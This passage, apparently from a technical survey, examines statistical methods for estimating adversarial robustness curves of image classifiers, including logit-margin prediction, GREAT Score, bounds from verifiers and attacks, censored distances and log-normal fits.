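Some researchers have tried to save more computation by predicting which images are fragile. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, which takes one forward pass to compute. They call a classifier margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins are always farther from the decision boundary. For such a classifier, every ε has a threshold λ such that the images with logit margins above λ are exactly those whose label no perturbation of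 size ε can change.

The method attacks a random subset of perhaps 500 test images and uses the results to choose λ. It then estimates robust accuracy as the share of all 10,000 images that the classifier labels correctly with a logit margin above λ. A full curve needs a separate λ for each ε.

Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the Kendall rank correlation between logit margins and distances, which would be 1 for perfect consistency. They tested 32 robust networks under ℓ∞, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. The correlation was at least 0.68 for 30 networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. For most networks, attacking 300 images was enough to bring the average error in robust accuracy below 2 points, but the estimates were inaccurate for the two with weak correlations.

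The two-stage design comes close to this without assuming anything about scores. For a network with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, a random sample of 300 test images includes about 255 that the network classifies correctly. Attacking those 255 and multiplying the fraction that remain correctly classified by the clean accuracy on all 10,000 images estimates robust accuracy with an average error of about 2.1 points. The published results therefore don't establish a large advantage for the logit margin.

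The method probably fails on the two weak networks because of how it chooses λ. It considers only thresholds that flag at least 80% of the fragile images in the subset. If logit margins barely predict distances, such a threshold also flags many robust images, so the estimate of robust accuracy is too low. One can measure this error on the attacked images and subtract it. Suppose the prediction is wrong for 10% of 500 attacked images, with errors in both directions about equally common. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for a plain sample of 500 with robust accuracy near 50%. Poor predictions make the corrected estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided that λ was chosen on other images.

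The method also assumes that the attack finds nearly minimal perturbations and that new images resemble those used to set λ. Ngnawé and colleagues leave other kinds of images to future work. They also suggest using the method without labels, but it would then estimate the prediction-change curve instead of R.

### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, dispense with both attacks and real images. Their target is the mean distance over all inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so accuracy doesn't reduce the number of usable inputs. They replace the test set with images from a generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in a dataset. In place of each ℓ2 distance they use

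√(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct label − highest confidence in any other label, 0).

Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so no image can score more than about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over the generated images, of which there were 500 in most of the experiments. AutoAttack took between 800 and 2,000 times as much computing time on the same images.

A theorem in the paper gives the required sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within t of its expected value if

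n ≥ 32e·ln(2/δ)/t².

For t = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 128,000 images. With 500 images, it guarantees only t = 0.80, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.25. This bound is much looser than necessary. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values in a known range, to the score for each class. Applied to the overall average, the same inequality requires only about 1,160 images for t = 0.05 and guarantees t = 0.076 with 500.

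Neither bound shows that the score is close to the mean distance. Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound, but it can't be one in general. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant changes no predictions, so every minimal perturbation stays the same size. But softmax, the function usually used to convert raw scores into confidences, then gives the top label a confidence close to 1, so every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, even if a perturbation of 0.01 would fool the network. The proof limits the effect of shifting the generator's random input, whereas an attacker changes the finished image.

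The GREAT Score might still be useful for ranking networks. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, its rank correlation with robust accuracy on RobustBench was 0.66. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by adjusting the conversion to confidences until the ranking matched distances from an attack on the same networks. The adjusted score therefore loses the advantage of not needing attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues list clean accuracies for nine of the 17 networks. Across these nine, the rank correlation with robust accuracy is 0.73 for clean accuracy alone and 0.72 for the unadjusted GREAT Score.

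Shah and colleagues reproduced the correlation of 0.66 and tried using clean accuracies instead of the attack to adjust the conversion. They report that this raises the correlation to 0.871. But the adjusted scores in their results table have a rank correlation of only about 0.52 with the robust accuracies, which is lower than before the adjustment.

The method also assumes that generated images are as hard to classify robustly as real ones, and Li and colleagues' results contradict this. Under AutoAttack, all 17 networks had robust accuracy 5 to 14 points higher on the generated images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. The networks' rankings on the two image sets had a correlation of only 0.73, although the attack was the same. Generating more images would reduce the sampling error but not this difference.

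In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested GREAT Score with ten unlabelled public photographs of faces or places. Averaged over eight combinations of image source and model group, it ordered 49% of model pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence about how well it works as intended, with hundreds of labelled images resembling the classifier's own data.

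## Curves built from bounds, timeouts and failed attacks

The intervals and bands described so far assume exact distances. In practice, attacks and verifiers give only bounds, and either can fail to return anything. This uncertainty about the tested inputs' distances is measurement error, which, unlike sampling error, does not shrink as the number of inputs grows.

### Two curves around the true one

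Suppose that a verifier proves a correctly classified input safe up to size L, and an attack finds an adversarial perturbation of size U. The true distance D is then larger than L and at most U. For a whole sample, define three shares at each ε, all of which include the misclassified inputs:

- A(ε) is the share that the attack fools with a perturbation of size at most ε.
- R̂(ε) is the share that some perturbation of size at most ε can fool.
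- V(ε) is the share that the verifier has not proved safe at ε.

Every input that counts towards A also counts towards R̂, and every input that counts towards R̂ also counts towards V. Therefore

A(ε) ≤ R̂(ε) ≤ V(ε)

at every ε, and the two measured curves enclose the sample's true curve. In terms of robust accuracy, the true value lies between the share of inputs proved robust and the share that survive the attack.

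*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses this interval to judge verifiers. On one MNIST network, the more precise of its two verifiers proved only 22% of inputs robust, partly because it often failed to converge. Running a faster, less precise verifier first raised the proved share to 36% and cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. The upper limit was 48%, so the interval shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. A proof from any one verifier is enough, so one can keep the largest lower bound for each input, just as one keeps the smallest upper bound from several attacks.

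### A band that covers both errors

The DKW inequality says that, with 95% probability, R̂ is within h = 1.36/√n of the population's curve R at every ε. We can't observe R̂, but we know that it lies between A and V. With at least 95% probability, therefore,

A(ε) − h ≤ R(ε) ≤ V(ε) + h at every ε.

Suppose that, at some ε, a verifier proves 40% of inputs robust and 55% survive an attack.

| Inputs | Half-width h | 95% band for robust accuracy | Width |
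|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 35.7% to 59.3% | 23.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 38.6% to 56.4% | 17.8 points |
| No sampling error | 0 | 40% to 55% | 15 points |

Using ten times as many inputs narrows the band by 5.8 points, whereas halving the gap between verifier and attack on the original 1,000 inputs would narrow it by 7.5 points. For a single ε chosen in advance, the band can instead run from the lower Wilson limit for the proved share to the upper Wilson limit for the surviving share, which gives 37.0% to 58.1% with 1,000 inputs.

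The 95% refers only to the choice of inputs. The band makes no assumption about how the measurement errors are distributed, but it requires the bounds to be correct. An attack's result is easy to check, but a lower bound is only as reliable as the verifier's software. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested five verifiers on 225 cases constructed to be robust. Several verifiers wrongly reported that some cases were not robust, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact distance. These errors were often due to limits on numerical precision. In a separate test with cases that were not robust, a popular verifier declared some of them robust because of a bug that its developers have since fixed.

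The second kind of mistake is worse for a robustness curve because it lowers V and can leave the true curve outside the band. Attacking the same inputs can catch some of these mistakes. If an attack finds a perturbation smaller than a size the verifier certified as safe, the proof is wrong.

### Verification gaps in practice

Bosman and colleagues use three measures of how well a verifier has determined a set of distances. The verification gap of an image is the smallest ε at which the verifier found an adversarial example minus the largest ε it proved safe. A critical termination occurs when any query between those two values runs out of time or memory, so the gap may be larger than one grid step. An image is unsolved if none of its queries returned an answer.

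For the 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs (2.6%) had a critical termination, and none were unsolved. Larger networks and adversarial training gave much worse results. The table shows some of the results on test images, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Network | Training | Critical terminations | Unsolved | Mean gap | Grid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn, MNIST | ordinary | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
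| nn, MNIST | PGD | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | PGD | 84.6% | 0% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 43.9% | 29.8% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 29.8% | 61.7% | 0.023 | 0.004 |

The rate of critical terminations is hard to interpret by itself. On CIFAR-10 it is lower after PGD training only because more images are unsolved, and unsolved images can't have a critical termination. The PGD-trained MNIST network has a high rate, but its mean gap is barely larger than one grid step, so its curve is still precise.

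The mean gap is more informative because it equals the area between the two curves. The area above each curve is a mean distance, so the area between them is the mean of U minus the mean of L. If both curves for the traffic-sign network rose from 0 to 1 between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, and the mean gap were 0.029, the curves would be 29 percentage points apart on average over that range.

The percentages for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correspond to 47 correctly classified test images. Of these, 29 were unsolved and 14 had a critical termination, which leaves four with distances known to within one grid step. The 18 solved images have a mean critical ε of 0.006, and adding the mean gap gives a mean upper bound of about 0.029, nearly five times as large. Bosman and colleagues judged these results too poor and excluded the network from further analysis.

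### Leaving out unresolved inputs

If a curve leaves out misclassified inputs, an evaluator can always add them back, because their distances are zero. Leaving out inputs on which the verifier timed out is a second selection problem, and it is harder to correct because their distances are unknown.

In the ten-input example, dropping inputs on which the verifier times out can make the estimate too high or too low. The distances are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.1, so the true R(1) is 50%. If the verifier times out on the three most robust inputs and we drop them, five of the remaining seven fail at ε = 1 and the estimate is 71%. If we instead drop the inputs at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 because of timeouts, three of the remaining seven fail and the estimate is 43%.

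Timeouts are unlikely to be random. Bosman and colleagues found that the hardest queries are those with ε close to the boundary between safe and unsafe values. Just below that boundary, the classifier's worst-case margin is positive but so small that the verifier needs very precise bounds to prove it. Fragile inputs are often easier, because an attack can quickly find an adversarial example, while a proof has to rule out every perturbation. Larger perturbations also tend to be harder to verify. For example, the method in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proved 99.8% of candidate cases robust when three pixels could change, but 86.6% when five could.

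For CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues chose not to replace unsolved images with easier ones, because this would bias the distribution towards images that are easy to verify. They were right, but a curve drawn from only the 18 solved images has the same bias, since it also leaves out the images that the verifier could not solve. Replacements would have enlarged the sample without removing the bias.

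Comparing the two bounds on the solved images doesn't reveal the problem either. For the FGSM-trained version of this network, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of lower and upper bounds, and they exempt it from their warning about low-quality distributions. But the verifier solved only 17 of the 35 correctly classified test images, and the test becomes easier to pass as fewer images are solved. With 17 values in each group, the curves must differ by about 47 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for significance, so two very different curves would pass.

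A safer approach is to keep every input and assume the worst in both directions. Let m be the share of inputs that are unresolved at ε, and let q be the share of resolved inputs that fail. The share of the whole sample that fails then lies between

(1 − m)q and (1 − m)q + m.

The lower limit is the value if every unresolved input is safe, and the upper limit is the value if every one fails. In the ten-input example, the limits are 50% and 80% in the first case and 30% and 60% in the second, so both ranges contain the true 50%.

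By these limits, the more checks time out, the more dropping them can change the result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses a verifier to study parts of networks, reports robustness only for cases where the check finished. In its main results, 1% of checks timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. Dropping 1% of cases can change the result by at most one percentage point, and dropping 5% by at most five. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, however, m is 61.7%. If half of the 18 solved images failed at some ε, the share of all 47 that fail could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

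Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. A binary search over the range used for CIFAR-10 starts near ε = 0.2, where an ordinary attack would almost certainly succeed, but for unsolved images even this first query returned no result. Across training and test images, the PGD-trained network had 219 timeouts and 7,829 other errors, so the main obstacle was probably memory or software, not the time limit. A separate attack on each unsolved image would have given an upper bound with little computation. The lower bound would still be zero, but the image could then count towards both A and V.

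### Censored distances

Statisticians call a value censored when they know only a range that contains it. A robustness evaluation can produce several kinds of censoring.

| Result for a correctly classified input | What it implies about D |
|---|---|
| Proof up to L, adversarial example at U | L < D ≤ U (interval censoring) |
| Proof up to T, the largest size tested | D > T (right censoring) |
| Adversarial example at U, no proof | 0 < D ≤ U |
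| Failed attack with budget T, no proof | D > 0 |

The last row is easy to misread as D > T. Recording the input as safe up to T gives the curve for that attack, which can be far below the classifier's own curve. Dropping such inputs is no better, because it removes inputs that are hard to fool and makes the classifier look less robust than the attack results suggest.

Right censoring at a fixed T does not affect the curve up to T, because we know whether each input fails at every smaller perturbation size. The median is also unaffected if at least half of the inputs fail at sizes up to T, but the mean depends on the distances beyond T.

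If the proofs stop at different perturbation sizes for different inputs, one can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers apply when some patients leave a study early. It starts by counting all inputs as robust and, at each observed distance d, multiplies the share still robust by 1 − f/k, where f is the number of inputs with distance d and k is the number still under observation just before d.

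Suppose three inputs have exact distances of 2, 5 and 9, and a verifier proves two others safe up to 4 and 6 before it times out. At d = 2, one of the five inputs fails, so the share still robust falls to 4/5. The input proved safe up to 4 then drops out of the calculation. At d = 5, one of the remaining three fails, and the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or 53%. The estimated R(5) is therefore 47%, while the worst-case limits are 40% and 60%. The estimate divides the weight of the input proved safe up to 4 equally among the three inputs that remain.

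The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if, at every ε, the inputs whose records end there are neither more nor less robust than the other inputs that are still safe. This condition holds if the evaluator stops at random sizes, or if a computer crashes for reasons unrelated to the images. It probably fails for timeouts. If queries are slowest near the boundary, an input whose proof stops at 4 is likely to have a distance just above 4. The estimate would treat it like any other input still safe at 4 and make the classifier look too robust. A verifier with loose bounds can also stall far below the distance of a very robust input, which would make the classifier look less robust than it is.

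Kaplan–Meier also does not use upper bounds from attacks. Turnbull's estimator extends the method to intervals, but it too assumes that how the intervals arise is unrelated to the distances within them.

An evaluator can test an unresolved image again, whereas medical researchers usually can't observe patients who have left a study. A good check is to rerun the verifier on a random sample of the unresolved images with much more time and memory. If it resolves the whole sample, the results can be used to estimate robustness on the remaining unresolved images, without any assumption about why the first runs failed. For example, if 20% of inputs are unresolved and 50 of them are retested, the sampling adds at most 1.4 percentage points to the standard error of R at a given ε. If some sampled images remain unresolved, the worst-case limits still apply to the share of inputs they represent.

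### Rounding to a grid

Testing only certain values of ε produces interval censoring even when every query finishes. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end of each step, so every recorded distance on their MNIST grid is too small by up to 0.002. If distances are spread evenly within the steps, the mean is too low by about 0.001, and adding half a step corrects it.

The curve has no rounding error at the grid values when read correctly. An image fails at 0.005 exactly when its recorded value is below 0.005, so R̂(0.005) is the share of recorded values strictly below 0.005. A standard plot of the empirical distribution function instead shows the share at or below 0.005. That share also counts images that the verifier proved safe at 0.005, and it equals R̂(0.007).

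How much this matters depends on how steeply the curve rises. For CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues used steps of 1/255 because they were interested in whole-pixel changes. One ordinarily trained convolutional network has a mean critical ε that rounds to 0.000, so its curve from lower bounds is almost a single jump. A PGD attack at 4/255 leaves it with only 3% robust accuracy. Comparing networks this fragile would require a much finer grid between 0 and 4/255.

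### Narrowing the gap for larger networks

Complete verifiers can in principle settle every case, but a time limit makes them incomplete in practice, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Recent work has produced better bounds within the same time limits, although mostly for networks that are small by current standards.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves lower bounds for ℓ2 perturbations. Fast verifiers usually enclose the set of allowed ℓ2 perturbations in a box. With n pixel values, the box's corners are √n times as far from the image as the largest allowed perturbation, which is a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10. SDP-CROWN avoids much of the resulting looseness in the bounds and adds only one parameter per layer. The table gives results for the first 200 test images and a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters.

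| Method | Proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 seconds |
| β-CROWN, with branching | 5% | 289 seconds |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 seconds in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 seconds |

A PGD attack left 72.5% of the images correctly classified. SDP-CROWN reduced the gap between this upper bound and the verified lower bound from 70 points to 9. Sampling error with 200 images adds 9.6 points on each side, so the combined band runs from 53.9% to 82.1%. Sampling now accounts for about two thirds of the band's width, so testing more images would narrow it more than using a better verifier.

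These results are for favourable conditions, however. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which makes them easier to verify. The perturbation size was 8/255, or about 0.03, which is one sixteenth of RobustBench's ℓ2 budget. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% of images robust, while a much slower semidefinite method proved 53%, close to the upper bound of 54% set by the attack. The slower method took about 0.3 hours per image and needed too much computation to run on any of the other networks.

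In November 2026, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* introduced a version of SDP-CROWN that, even without branching, proves more images robust on its benchmarks than strong verifiers that branch. For changes of up to five pixels, Deng and colleagues proved 87.2% of candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method.

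Another way to reduce timeouts is to reuse work between queries. The queries in a search for the critical ε differ only in ε, but verifiers normally start each one from scratch. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) carried information over between such queries and solved 170 cases that had timed out. On the attack side, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier with an optimisation method that gets much closer to the worst-case margin than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

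For much larger networks, the most practical lower bounds come from building the network with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change. This constant replaces the steepest gradient in the lower bound described earlier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that the resulting bound takes only one forward pass to compute. Every correctly classified input therefore gets a lower bound, and none is left out because of a timeout. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built ImageNet networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters.

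The bounds can still be far below the true distances. In Chiu and colleagues' experiments, SDP-CROWN proved more images robust than the Lipschitz methods did on every network, even though training had kept the Lipschitz constants small. For a large existing network not designed for verification, the known upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are usually very loose. The lower bounds on distance may therefore be close to zero, in which case the combined band extends from almost no robust accuracy to slightly above the robust accuracy measured by the attack.

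## Fitting a log-normal distribution to the distances

The estimates so far assume nothing about the curve's shape, which is partly why they need so many distances. If we knew that distances follow a standard family of distributions, we could estimate the whole curve from a small sample, including its height at perturbation sizes below the smallest measured distance. Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε values of most of their MNIST networks are compatible with one such family, the log-normal. They conclude that it should be possible to determine a network's robustness without evaluating many inputs.

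### Definition and fitting

A distance D has a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm has a normal distribution. If ln D has mean m and standard deviation s, the conditional curve is

R_c(ε) = Φ((ln ε − m)/s) for ε > 0,

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The median distance is e^m, and s determines the spread. With s = 0.5, about two thirds of the distances lie between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median.

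When the distances are exact, m and s are usually estimated by the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. In the earlier ten-input example, the eight correctly classified inputs have distances from 0.5 to 4.1, which give m = 0.42 and s = 0.66. The fitted median is e^0.42, or 1.52, and the fitted R_c(1) is 26%, compared with the actual 37.5% (3/8).

A verifier usually gives only a range for each distance. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, fits the curve to such ranges directly. If the distance lies between L and U, the image contributes the probability

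Φ((ln U − m)/s) − Φ((ln L − m)/s),

and the best-fitting m and s are those that make the product of these probabilities largest. This also works when L is zero, because the second term is then zero.

Bosman and colleagues suggest that the distances may be log-normal because the gradients of conventionally trained networks tend to be nearly log-normal. In the linear approximation, a distance D is the score gap divided by the size of the gradient, so ln D is the logarithm of the gap minus the logarithm of the gradient's size. For D to be log-normal, the gap must also have a suitable distribution, which is doubtful for images that the network barely classifies correctly, because their gaps are close to zero.

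### Which networks pass

Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distances were log-normal, with about 100 images per network. The test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 conventionally trained networks; the exception was net_256x4. Results for their other networks were much less consistent. The table shows how many networks passed on test images.

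| Networks | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 11 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 |

(The counts leave out six networks with lower bounds of zero, for which Bosman and colleagues marked the test invalid. After PGD training, the larger of the two fully connected traffic-sign networks passed on test images but failed on training images.)

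The three passes on traffic signs and the five on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that the distances are log-normal. In all three traffic-sign passes and two of the CIFAR-10 passes, the smallest distance recorded for a test image is 0.000. Since the distances lie on a grid with steps of 1/255, this must be exactly zero, which a log-normal distribution cannot produce. The other three passes use 17, 17 and 25 images, so few that the fitted curve could be wrong by 27 percentage points or more and still pass.

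In an earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) favoured the normal distribution. They wanted to detect attacks by checking whether the distances of incoming images still follow the usual distribution. They measured distances for 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 networks and tested them for normality. They report that 25 networks passed and nine failed at a significance level of 0.05, but 12 of their p-values are below 0.05 and nine are below 0.01.

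Bosman and colleagues say their log-normal result contradicts this finding, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues mostly used a fast verifier that gives only lower bounds on the distances. On one small network, the nonzero bounds ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact distances, so the bounds could have a different distribution from the distances themselves. Liu and colleagues computed exact distances only for that network, and those distances failed the normality test.

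### How much a pass proves

With 100 distances, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a proposed curve only if it differs from the empirical curve by at least about 13.6 percentage points somewhere. If the true distribution is log-normal with a median of 0.06 and s = 0.5, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is never more than 10 points away from it, so the test would often accept the wrong family.

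The threshold of 13.6 points also assumes that m and s were fixed before anyone saw the data. Fitting them to the same distances pulls the curve towards the sample and makes the largest gap smaller. Lilliefors worked out corrected thresholds for this case in 1967. For 100 distances, the corrected 5% threshold is about 8.9 points. A test that uses 13.6 instead rejects a true log-normal in fewer than 1% of samples and fails to reject many distributions that are not log-normal.

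Bosman and colleagues don't say how they chose m and s for the test. They probably used the lenient threshold, because their plots show log-normal curves fitted to the 100 images and they mention no correction. Weng and colleagues may have used a lenient threshold too. They treated passing this test as evidence that their gradient samples follow an extreme-value distribution, and for ten of their 11 networks at least 98% of the samples passed in every setting. A correctly calibrated test would pass only about 95% even if the distribution were right.

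### The check with 400 images

On the 400 additional training images that Bosman and colleagues measured for five of the MNIST networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. (A caption in the same appendix says that log-normality could not be rejected "in all cases", but the p-values it describes compare the 100 images with the 400 and don't test for any particular shape.)

They say this is because the test becomes "overly conservative" for large samples, especially with discrete data, meaning that it rejects too easily. Sample size alone can't make the test do that. If the distribution is exactly log-normal and its parameters are known, the test rejects it 5% of the time whether there are 100 distances or 400. A larger sample does make the test more likely to detect a real misfit, because the threshold falls from 13.6 percentage points with 100 distances to 6.8 with 400.

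Rounding the distances to a grid explains the gap better, but probably not fully. Three of the five networks have mean distances near 0.07, and their log-normal curves rise by at most 3 points within one grid step of 0.002. A curve fitted to the rounded values passes near the middle of each step, so rounding adds only about 1.5 points to the gap. It adds about 3 points for the other two networks, whose distances are about half as large.

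The fitting procedure could also have caused some rejections. If Bosman and colleagues compared the 400 images with the curve fitted to the first 100, errors in fitting that curve would count as misfit. Even if the distances were log-normal, the gap between the data and the curve at the median alone would then exceed the rejection threshold about 15% of the time. That could account for one or two rejections, though the networks share the same images, so several could be rejected together.

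The simplest explanation is that the distances are not quite log-normal and that 100 images were too few to show it. Kielhöfer used about 1,000 images for each of three MNIST networks and concluded that the distribution is "not log-normal, but close to it", which supports this explanation.

### Extrapolating to small perturbations

A distribution that is close to log-normal in the middle can differ greatly from a log-normal near zero. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that fail under each of the two distributions compared earlier.

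| Perturbation size ε | Log-normal | Normal with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 5.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 0.03 | 8.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.06 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.10 | 85% | 81% |

The log-normal and normal fits put nearly the same share of inputs below 0.10, but their shares below 0.01 differ by a factor of about 300. The normal fit also puts 3% of inputs below zero, although distances cannot be negative. Removing the negative part and rescaling the rest still leaves 2.5% of inputs below 0.01, about 150 times the log-normal share. If none of 100 measured images fails at 0.01, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The sample is then compatible with both 0.02% and 2.5%, so the choice of distribution determines the estimate.

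The smallest measured distances suggest that the log-normal overstates robustness here. For the training images of net_256x6, the critical ε has a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035, which correspond to a log-normal with a median of 0.064 and s = 0.47. The smallest critical ε among the 97 images is 0.001, so the verifier found an adversarial example at 0.003 unless the queries in between failed. Under the fitted curve, the probability that an image has a distance of 0.003 or less is about 3 in 100 billion. Fitting the logarithms directly would give a wider curve, but even with s = 0.7, the probability of finding such an image among 97 is about 1 in 1,000. The smallest critical ε among the test images is also 0.001.

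This network passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because one image in 97 moves the empirical curve by only about one percentage point. A test that gives more weight to the tails, such as the Anderson–Darling test, would be more suitable. *RoMA* (2021) uses that test for a related extrapolation. It randomly perturbs a single image 10,000 times, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label each time, and fits a normal distribution to estimate how often random perturbations would cause an error. Passing the test with 10,000 values is much stronger evidence than passing it with 100, although *RoMA*'s values are confidences around one image rather than distances across many images.

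If the distances are log-normal, fitting the distribution needs fewer images than reading quantiles from the sorted distances, and how many fewer depends on the part of the curve. Let z be the point where Φ(z) = p. In large samples, the logarithm of the p-quantile has variance s²(1 + z²/2)/n when it comes from the fit and s²p(1 − p)/(nφ(z)²) when it is read from the sorted distances, where φ is the standard normal density. The second variance divided by the first is how many times more images are needed for the same precision without the log-normal assumption.

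| Quantile | Images needed without the assumption, relative to a log-normal fit |
|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 1.6 times as many |
| 5% | 1.9 times as many |
| 1% | 3.8 times as many |
| 0.1% | 15 times as many |

The saving is large only for quantiles where 100 images are too few to check the fit, and is modest for the rest. The figure for the 5% quantile agrees with experiments by Kielhöfer and colleagues, who used that quantile as their Robustness Margin. To reliably identify the more robust of two networks, they needed about 100 images with a log-normal fit and about 200 without one.

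The fit is less dependable with fewer images. In the thesis, Kielhöfer repeatedly estimated the 5% quantile from about 30 images and compared each estimate's 95% interval with the interval from all of the roughly 1,000 images. The two intervals overlapped about 80% of the time. They would have overlapped at least 95% of the time if the log-normal assumption were correct and the larger sample's interval contained the true value.

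When a particular small ε matters in practice, testing many images at that ε alone is safer. This takes one verifier query per image, compared with about 12 for the full search on MNIST. However, showing that at most 0.02% of correctly classified images fail would require testing about 15,000 of them with no failures, which is more images than the MNIST test set contains.

### Adding the misclassified inputs

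All these fits describe only correctly classified inputs. The curve for all inputs needs a separate mass of 1 − a at zero for the misclassified ones:

R(0) = 1 − a, and R(ε) = 1 − a + a·Φ((ln ε − m)/s) for ε > 0.

This model has three parameters, one of which, the accuracy a, can be estimated from the whole labelled test set. In the ten-input example, the fitted R(1) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.41, and the true value is 0.5. Comparing two classifiers by their fitted medians alone would reintroduce the selection bias of the conditional curve.

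The model also has an odd gap just above zero. With 94% accuracy, a median of 0.06 and s = 0.5, it puts 6% of inputs at exactly zero and almost none between zero and 0.01, so R(0.01) is still 6.0%. If the signed margins from the earlier truncation model were instead normally distributed, with the same accuracy and the same median distance among correct inputs, R(0.01) would be 10.0%, because another 4% of inputs would be correctly classified but within 0.01 of the boundary.

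Measurements by Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect correctly classified inputs very close to the decision boundary. On a convolutional MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy, 14% of misclassified images, or about 0.2% of all images, had a measured distance to the nearest change of label below 0.002. If margins vary smoothly across the boundary, a similar share should lie within 0.002 on the correct side. A log-normal curve that matches their figures for correctly classified images at distances of 0.010 and 0.016 predicts only about three such images in a billion. They found no correctly classified image below 0.006 in two samples of 100, but at a rate of 0.2%, samples of that size would contain fewer than one image below 0.002 on average. Their distances are lower bounds, so the true share this close to the boundary may be smaller.
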